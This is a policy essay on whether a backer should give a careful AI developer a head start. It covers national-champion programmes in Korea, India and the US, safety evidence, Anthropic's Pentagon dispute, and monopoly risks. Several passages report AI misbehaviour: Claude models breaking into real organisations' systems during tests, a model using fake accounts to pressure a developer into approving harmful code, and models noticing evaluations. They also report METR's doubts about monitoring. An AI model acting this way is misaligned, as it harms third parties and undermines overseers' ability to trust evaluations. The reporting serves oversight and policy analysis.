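The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, according to *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* (서, 2026), published before the decision. If the ministry converted the scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only 4 points in the total. A vice-minister said Motif had fallen behind on how usable and widely applicable its model was. Those are reasonable criteria, but a slightly different formula could have produced a different champion. LG had earned the highest benchmark score in the first round, seven months before it came last on the international index.

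The scoring formula had no separate category for safety. The ministry did praise LG's model for reliability and risk management, so the judges seem to have considered safety. But a team could not tell in advance how many points an extra month of safety testing would earn, though it knew exactly how many depended on benchmarks.

If safety were added to the formula, teams would optimise for the safety test. One professor had a similar worry about foreign indices, 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, a survey of experts on the next round: giving them too much weight would mean spending the national budget to climb a foreign leaderboard. The experts also wanted eliminated teams to be able to continue, so that the country would not lose their work. That makes sense for building an industry, but a government that keeps helping the losers does not give the winner much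 of a lead.

The government now doubts its original plan. It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, then start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as saying that the two programmes will serve different needs. He wants the new one partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. This is a safety aim of a sort, but it is a reason to build a stronger model rather than to build one more slowly. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University pointed out that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will probably use its model and ignore the original programme's.

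The Korean teams have therefore spent more than a year competing for a position that may be worth much less than they expected. A backer can't move an AI company decisively ahead if the target rises faster than the backer's budget. Progress abroad overtook Korea's target in about a year, and the largest American developers were using hundreds of thousands of chips while the Korean teams shared about a thousand.

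### India's subsidised chips for Sarvam

India came closer to choosing one company. In April 2025 its government picked Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, from 67 applicants to build the country's first state-backed large language model. The support was close to a pure head start, since it gave Sarvam the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, at a subsidy of roughly 990 million rupees (about $12 million).

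Officials wanted a model built by Indians that could run in India and handle Indian languages and speech well. They did not present Sarvam as the most cautious applicant. The national AI programme funds safety work through a separate strand, which supports researchers but does not give developers more chips for being cautious.

Sarvam's time as the only chosen company was also short. The government added three developers in May 2025 and another eight that September, for a total of twelve. Sarvam still had the largest early allocation, and in February 2026 it presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The subsidy gave Sarvam an advantage over other Indian start-ups, and its models were respectable for a young company, but it remained far behind leading developers such as OpenAI and Google.

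India and South Korea, two possible precedents, both help companies that are far behind, hoping to make them competitive. Modest help for a trailing company can make a race closer, but here the gap is so large that the help probably has little effect in either direction.

### More than two dozen American champions

The leading AI companies are American, so the United States' choice of champions could matter more. On 15 November 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration would name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*, summarised the aim as helping American companies win business abroad from Chinese ones. Reuters could not immediately confirm the plan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms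 as 'national champions'*.

The next day the Commerce Department announced a list of 33 consortia rather than individual companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that each offers foreign buyers a complete package, from chips and data to models, security and applications. American diplomats will present the packages as a menu. The consortia will also get quicker export licence reviews and priority in referrals for federal financing.

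The list is so long because the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) promised to designate every proposal that officials found to be in the national interest, without ranking them. A company may belong to several consortia at once. Groups of companies filed 78 applications, and officials accepted about two in five for the first list. In the program's rules, "National Champion Enterprises" means foreign companies that supply the main hardware or the models for a package sold in their own country.

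Officials judge a proposal on four criteria: compliance with the programme's rules, support for the president's export policy, implications for national security, and cybersecurity. Applicants have to describe how they will protect data and secure their systems. The national-security criterion also includes "other risk-mitigation considerations", which would let officials ask about dangerous capabilities, but nothing requires them to. A developer could halve its safety testing without breaking any of the published conditions.

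A place on the list does not guarantee a company a licence, a loan or a sale, according to the International Trade Administration, and the Commerce Department can still help companies outside the programme. The agency's July statement on the applications likewise described support that packages "may" receive. Anthropic was reportedly included despite its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, which illustrates how loosely official favour can work.

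If every leading developer gets the same help, none of them gains a lead over the others. In the all-pay auction, equal head starts cancel out, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader's lead is unchanged, so it has no more room for safety than before. The programme may even intensify the race a little, because it mainly makes foreign sales easier to win, which raises the value of having the best model to sell. If better access to foreign customers made winning worth 10 percent more, evenly matched developers in an all-pay auction would together spend 10 percent more on trying to win.

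China will probably compete with them. Stan notes that Chinese state media reported in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had official clearance to take their models overseas. The American programme is growing too. A second phase opened on 30 November that lets companies apply for help with a single foreign deal without first assembling a complete package.

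## Who would choose the developer, and would it stay careful?

The backer of a safety-focused developer would first have to work out which company was the most careful, which none of the governments that backed national champions had to do. The backer would then have to keep that company careful once it had the advantage. Both would be hard. Outside experts can't yet certify that even a cooperative developer is safe. The US government has penalised a developer in a dispute over military uses that the developer refused to allow, and leading developers have loosened some of their promises to slow down.

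### What a backer could use as evidence

A backer could compare developers' published safety policies, outside evaluations of their models, their grades in safety indices and their accident records. This evidence is more informative while little money depends on it. If billions of dollars' worth of chips went to the company with the best evidence, companies would have a reason to improve the evidence without improving their safety.

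A safety policy sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Companies would write longer policies if a backer rewarded them for making promises, and vaguer ones if it punished them for breaking promises, because a promise to act "as appropriate" can't be broken. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about safety are already too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. Companies report how well their models behave in tests, but she points out that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

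The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and none of the seven companies scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The reviewers relied on published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company could raise its grade by publishing its whistleblowing policy, which is far easier than delaying a model. A backer also can't tell from a gap of a third of a grade whether one company is slightly or vastly more careful than another. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the size of that difference can determine whether a discount does any good.

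Accident records are less objective than they seem, because the number of accidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. Staff noticed that the search had missed some transcripts only when they were gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

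Suppose a careful developer has 10 accidents and finds 90 percent of them, while a careless one has 30 and finds 20 percent. The careful developer reports nine and the careless one reports six. A backer that rewarded fewer reported accidents would choose the careless developer, and would give both companies a reason to stop looking for accidents.

More embarrassingly, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* disclosed that some contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026 had run without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. About 133 million chats were affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the company had revealed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. It would be less likely to do so again if it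 lost a large grant as a result.

Databases kept by outsiders avoid this problem but have their own errors. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. It lists *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026), although this was a legal dispute and no AI system had malfunctioned.

### A cooperative developer that nobody could certify

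Expert evaluation should be harder to game than a questionnaire. The best evidence on how well it works comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic, which has given outsiders unusually wide access.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals that nobody intended. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them trustworthy. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was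 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This result is awkward for a backer, because a head start in compute is meant to make the favoured developer more capable. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, the help would gradually remove the best reason to believe the developer is safe.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The claim rested partly on a survey of how staff used the models, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had since appeared, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the company's report alone.

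More access did not settle matters. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's evaluators saw extensive private data for a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

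That concern is reasonable, and a backer would share it, since leaks shrink the lead. But the further ahead a developer gets, the more of the evidence about its safety will be a trade secret. The public, and any rival that wanted to dispute the choice, would have to trust the evaluators.

Models can also distort an evaluation by noticing that they are being tested. In March, METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its August report. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a Claude model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because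 the models had realised they were being tested. A backer that rewarded good test results could not tell which explanation was right either.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that the evaluator METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. METR discloses the social ties. On staffing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are examining one of the world's largest AI developers.

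Anthropic may well be more careful than its competitors, and none of this suggests that it is less careful. But a backer would have to compare several developers, which is difficult because most of them have shown outsiders less than Anthropic has.

### What the Pentagon wanted from a developer

Even with perfect evidence, a government might choose the developer for other reasons. The US government's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest indication of what that government wants from an AI company.

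Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports the administration's view that the company was trying to dictate military policy. Officials held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits.

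President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic in February 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a category intended for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on or sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One of those laws, a 2018 law on federal purchasing, sends such challenges straight to the appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

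| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Early decision | 26 March: blocked the government's ban for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was retaliating against a critic | Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk |

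In California, Judge Rita Lin wrote that citing national security did not give the government "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage.

The judges in Washington were more deferential. In April they accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the military's freedom to decide how, and from whom, it gets its AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At a hearing in May, two of the three questioned whether a court could second-guess the defence secretary at all, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*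 (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority eventually accepted the government's argument about the company's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The split meant that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for anything else, and other agencies could keep buying it, as MeriTalk explained after the April decision. A week after Judge Lin's August ruling, a Pentagon official confirmed that the designation remained in force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

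The dispute is an imperfect test of whether governments reward safety. Anthropic objected to two uses of a working model, which is little evidence of whether it would delay a dangerous one. A military can also reasonably worry that a supplier might change its software during an operation. But anyone backing a careful developer wants a company that can hold back its own model, and here the government treated that ability as a threat. Other developers that want the government's support have reason to give up as much of that ability as they can.

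### The White House as gatekeeper

An executive order of June 2026 gave the US government a role in deciding who may use the most powerful models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains how it works. Officials use classified tests to measure how good a new model is at hacking. If the model scores above a secret threshold, they ask the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

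In practice the government's role soon grew. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing which organisations got early access to their best models for cybersecurity. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that both companies now needed the government's approval for the organisations they chose. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

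These officials judge models and customers, and nobody has asked them to rank developers by how careful they are. They could still favour a developer by approving its customers faster, and since the tests are secret, its rivals could not show the decision was unfair. The Federation of American Scientists recommends publishing the criteria for trusted partners and bringing in government-funded research centres, so that the assessors don't depend on developers for money. A backer choosing a favoured developer would need at least these protections.

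Companies already adapt to what officials seem to want. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that companies were pitching safety ideas to keep their federal contracts while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

A private backer would have different biases. Cloud providers earn more when their customers train bigger models, and investors usually want growth. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and sell it compute, so they profit if it expands quickly, whatever they think of its safety work.

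### Candidates who help to write the rules

Developers would also try to influence how the backer defined care. Anthropic's lobbying is a useful test of this because the company openly asks for regulation. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous models.

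In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would have let the government block models, but only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reported that the company conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

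Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considered the draft stronger than the rival bill in some respects and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than no law, because it would have replaced so much state law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, listed the draft among nine complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the bill better, but pointed out that Anthropic had backed California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was very unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

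Anthropic has considerable influence. It gave $20 million to Public First, a group supporting candidates who favour AI safety rules, while a rival group that wants lighter regulation planned to spend $125 million, according to *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill from three senators was thought to be the only one with a chance before 2027. The next month, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold.

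The leaked bill suggests that a developer that sincerely supports regulation will still prefer rules it finds easy to follow. It isn't evidence that Anthropic wanted an advantage over its competitors, because it would have applied to them too. The temptation to push for convenient rules would be stronger if a large head start depended on how care was defined. Anthropic might propose defining a careful developer as one with outside evaluators in its offices, which it already has, while Google might emphasise protection against theft, which is easier for a company that owns its data centres.

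### What developers' promises gained and lost

Even if the backer chose well, the developer would still have to use its lead for safety. The best guide to whether it would is how well developers have kept their earlier promises.

OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. It added research into newer dangers, such as models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards, and stopped tracking persuasion as one of the main risks, saying other rules already covered it. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the decision publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. But the clause makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on what a less careful company does.

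Google both loosened and tightened its safety commitments in 2025. In February it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, saying that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. In September, Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework, adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and giving more attention to models that might resist being shut down. The framework also cautions that one company's safeguards do much less good if the rest of the industry does not adopt them.

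Anthropic's change was the largest. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest protections on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to promise to stop alone while competitors raced ahead.

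In exchange, the new policy required regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals and some outside review. METR would have had much less to criticise without those reports. Outsiders now learn more about what Anthropic is doing, but Anthropic's promise about what it will do in response is weaker.

Anthropic's policy still says that it would delay development if it judged that it was well ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, which is close to what a backer would want. A head start could make the first condition true. However, Anthropic would decide whether both conditions held, and such judgements are difficult. Five days after METR published its doubts about the early-warning threshold, Anthropic said that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

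Anthropic may also never feel far enough ahead to pause, because if its safety plan depends on staying in front, any pause puts that plan at risk. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible development is possible and so raises standards across the industry. He says this works much better from the frontier. One of Calvin's complaints was about a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

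A backer that made a developer's promises legally enforceable should expect the developer to promise less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million per violation. Calvin objected that Anthropic responded with a separate compliance document that was weaker than its main policy and had no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended both this document and the changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility.

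However, Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. Amodei lists other decisions that cost Anthropic money, including its strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies and its clash with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were real but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of these decisions.

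All three companies say competition keeps them from promising more. If they mean it, a developer that received a large lead should be willing to restore the promises it dropped, and a backer could ask for them before handing over any chips. Refusing would suggest that competition wasn't the company's only reason for dropping them, but a company that agreed might be careful or might just expect nobody to enforce the agreement.

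### Terms that might hold a developer to its promise

The simplest way to enforce a promise is to provide the support in stages. Suppose a backer offers a developer compute worth 100 in four instalments and will stop if the developer breaks its promise. At some point the developer finds a flaw that calls for a four-month pause, and skipping the pause would be worth 40 to it. It will pause only if the compute it has yet to receive is worth more than 40.

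| Instalments received | Still to come, if each is 25 | Still to come, if they are 10, 20, 20 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With equal instalments, the developer stops pausing after the third. If the backer holds back half of the compute until the end, the developer keeps pausing for longer, but nothing restrains it after the last instalment. Detection matters just as much, because if the backer has only a 50% chance of noticing a skipped pause, the developer's expected loss from skipping it halves. The developer would then skip the pause even after the first of the equal instalments.

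Holding back half of the compute until later gives the backer more control over the developer. But if the developer starts behind, it also keeps the race close for longer, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A backer could avoid this conflict by choosing a developer that already leads.

Safety targets must be measurable. A developer required to spend a set share of its budget on safety can easily comply by relabelling ordinary research, since work that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product. Required test scores encourage training to the test. An inspector can more easily confirm a physical limit, such as a cap on the size of a training run, or a minimum wait between finishing a model and using it. However, a developer could do little during that wait.

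Outside inspectors would make all of these terms more credible. Amodei has compared evaluators in a company's offices to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank, unlike an AI company, can't dismiss its supervisor. A grant could solve this problem if the backer chose and paid the inspectors, and if the compute stopped whenever the developer shut them out. The inspectors would also need to see internal models, which may be running for months before the public hears of them.

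If the developer's privileges have an expiry date, they end unless the company persuades officials to renew them, so officials don't have to take on a powerful company to end them. Expiry works best for things the backer can take back, such as borrowed chips, but the developer keeps what it learned while using them.

Clawback, which means reclaiming help already given, has the same limit and is also politically fragile. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the US government paid chipmakers as they reached agreed milestones, and it could reclaim the money in some circumstances. Intel had received $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the government converted the rest of Intel's funding into shares. As part of that deal, the government gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion. Intel was struggling and the government wanted it to survive, so enforcing the original terms would have worked against that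 aim.

### Why the threat to withdraw loses its force

A government that relies on a developer has the same problem. Suppose ignoring a broken safety promise would do the government 3 units of harm. Replacing the developer would do it 1 unit of harm in the first year, and that figure would double every year as more agencies build their work around its models.

| Year | Cost of replacing the developer | Would the government withdraw its help? |
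|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 8 | No |

From the third year, the government loses more by carrying out the threat than by ignoring the breach. The developer can work this out too, so the contract stops restraining it. A head start makes this worse by weakening the alternatives. If rivals give up, as the policy intends, the government has nobody to switch to. NASA was in a milder version of this position when it agreed to pay Boeing extra for its capsule flights.

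The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that a government can't always drop an AI supplier quickly, even when it has others. The Pentagon had agreements with several other AI companies, yet the president's order gave the military six months to stop using Claude. The government was also using its power to get Anthropic's restrictions removed. A later administration might threaten a favoured developer in the same way, to make it either more or less careful, so the contract would have to protect the company's precautions from the government supporting it.

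Threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe. The government could keep using the developer's existing models while refusing it chips to train the next one, which would slow the company down without interrupting public services. It could also require a copy of each model that it could run without the developer's help, though the developer's cooperation would become valuable again as the copy fell behind newer systems. Both terms are easiest to obtain before the grant, while the backer still has the stronger bargaining position.

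## Would a head start create a lasting monopoly?

A government can credibly threaten to replace its favoured developer only while another company could take over. OpenAI's early technical lead lasted little more than a year, and a modest head start might fade just as quickly. A head start large enough to make rivals give up could last much longer, because several features of AI development help a company that is far ahead stay ahead.

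### How a temporary lead could become permanent

Developing a leading model costs a great deal, but answering one more question with it costs very little. Korinek and Vipra explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that this favours large companies, which can spread the development cost over more customers. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a company that has paid for it once can sell it in many industries.

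If development costs grow faster than the market, fewer companies can afford to compete. In the invented example below, the cost of developing a leading model triples every year, close to the growth in compute spending that Korinek and Vipra report. Revenue minus the cost of running the models only doubles each year.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Cost of a leading model ($ billion) | Companies the market can support | Companies if one takes 60% of revenue |
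|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 200 | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 400 | 180 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 800 | 540 | 1 | 1 |

The market becomes a natural monopoly in the fourth year, when it can support only one company. A head start that gave one developer 60 percent of the revenue would bring the monopoly forward by a year. But if revenue also tripled every year, the market could still support five companies. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

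Revenue also pays for compute. The company with the most customers can build the largest data centres, train a better model and attract still more customers. Investors weaken this link by paying for compute before a company has earned the money. Anthropic had made a net loss of $80.7 billion when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put its commitments at $441 billion. Rivals can keep up in this way only while investors expect them to win a large share of the market eventually, and investors could stop expecting that if the government announced that it had chosen another company.

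User data may help the leader too, since customers' questions and corrections can improve the next model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop and finds that the market tends towards monopoly once user data improves models quickly enough relative to how fast the data loses its value. Korinek and Vipra are less worried because they don't see user data as the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that more data can even favour the company that is behind if each extra piece helps much less than the one before.

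Customers may also find it hard to leave. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give the example of an AI agent that has learned its user's habits and preferences. A new supplier's agent would have to learn them again. Finally, a leader whose models speed up its own research might pull further ahead with each new model.

### Why several developers are still near the front

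OpenAI once had most of these advantages and still lost its technical lead. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft products based on GPT-4 had 69 percent of the generative AI market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' preferences. One of them, xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI still had far more users than any other developer, so its commercial lead lasted longer than its technical one.

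More recent figures also show competition. In the data behind Akimitsu's measure of concentration, no company had more than 19 percent of model use in July 2026. The data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many models. Its customers are probably more willing than most to switch models, so the figures may overstate competition. About two-thirds of the use on OpenRouter went to Chinese models that anyone can download and run. The US government could not remove those models from the market by favouring an American company.

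The supply of chips is far more concentrated. Akimitsu reports that a single company supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. If a backer gave its favoured developer first claim on scarce chips, rivals might be unable to buy enough at any price. This kind of head start is more likely to create a monopoly than a cash subsidy of the same value, because rivals' investors can match cash.

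The fierce competition among AI developers may not last. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms competed for years and lost a lot of money before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

### Higher prices and slower improvement

The recent fall in prices suggests what customers could lose. Within 20 months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI made its model more than three times as fast and cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a competitor had taken first place in the ranking. Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

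Better chips and software would have lowered costs under a monopoly too, but a monopolist could have kept more of the savings. The US military also paid less for satellite launches once SpaceX could compete for them.

A backer who wants to slow a dangerous race would welcome somewhat slower innovation. But a monopolist has no particular reason to slow dangerous research while still improving useful products. It could instead continue the dangerous research and neglect its products, since its customers would have no alternative.

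### When competition harms safety

Choi and colleagues show how competition can lead companies to release AI systems too early. In their model, two companies each have a new system that may be unsafe. Each can release its system immediately, or test it for one period and release it in the next.

Suppose each system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and testing would always reveal the problem. A monopolist earns 1 per period from a safe system and pays 4.5 in liability for an unsafe one. Releasing immediately would lose it 0.1 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5), so it would test first.

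When two companies compete, the first to release keeps more of the market later. Suppose the early company keeps 70 percent if both systems prove safe, compared with 50 percent if both companies had waited. The systems are built in similar ways, so their risks are related, and the chance that both are safe is 72 percent. By releasing early, a company then gains 0.72 × 0.2, or about 0.14, in the second period, which is more than the 0.1 it loses in the first. Both companies therefore release without testing, though each would have earned more if both had waited.

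| Early company's later share | Later gain from releasing early | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.04 | Both test first |
| 60% | 0.07 | Both test first, or both release early |
| 70% | 0.14 | Both release early |

In the middle row, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If one releases early, the other loses only 0.05 by joining in, because they split the market and its risks. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out.

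Companies in the model can also make the opposite mistake. Each may hold back and let its competitor experiment if tests are unreliable and one system's failure reveals a lot about the other's risks.

A head start that drove out the rival company would remove the pressure to release early, which is the strongest safety argument for a monopoly. But the monopolist would release at the best time for society only if it bore the right share of any harm. Choi and colleagues calculate this share from the benefit to customers. If customers gain as much from a safe system as the company earns, the company should bear half of the harm. No company could pay for half of a global catastrophe, so even a monopolist would tend to release dangerous systems too early.

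### When competition helps safety

Competition among a developer's customers can improve safety, even if the developer has no competitors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single developer that sells its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The agencies suffer when the model gives bad advice, so they will pay more for a safer one, and they can also train it further themselves. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

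The developer's safety work benefits all its customers, so it becomes more worthwhile as their number grows. Suppose the developer charges flat fees, every agency does some safety training of its own, and quadrupling the developer's safety data only doubles its usefulness to an agency. In Tsoy's formulas, the developer then collects four times as much safety data when the number of agencies doubles.

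However, if bargaining gives the developer only half the benefit, it collects just a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference with their own training, so their products are equally safe but cost more to produce. Tsoy also finds that stronger competition can reduce total spending on safety, because it leaves the agencies with less profit to invest.

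Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. It applies to mistakes that cost a customer money or damage its reputation, which the customer has a reason to pay to prevent. A travel agency, for example, has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. The model therefore doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues' finding, which concerns a company's temptation to release a system that could do enormous harm to others.

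If the favoured developer became careless, customers would also have no rival to switch to, whereas NASA had one when Boeing's capsule had problems. Choi and colleagues note that if many important services rely on one model, a single flaw could disrupt all of them at once.

Outsiders would also have less to compare the model with. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists testing each other's models as one way developers can work together, because it can reveal problems a company misses in its own work. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in 2025. A monopolist would have no competitor with similar expertise to run such tests, and the public would have no comparable system to show that a safer one was possible.

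### Power over other people

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that any AI system powerful enough to give one country a decisive military advantage would also give the people controlling it unprecedented power at home. They think a race would make this worse because it rewards speed and secrecy and leaves little room for public input. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would bring an extremely rapid jump in military power. A company that only sold the best office software would be rich and influential, but it couldn't ignore courts and elections.

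A government could hold this power instead of the company. If there were no other developers, officials who wanted a restriction removed, as the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do, would have to overcome resistance at only one company. Protections against seizure, such as Bostrom's, would reduce this danger but weaken elected officials' control.

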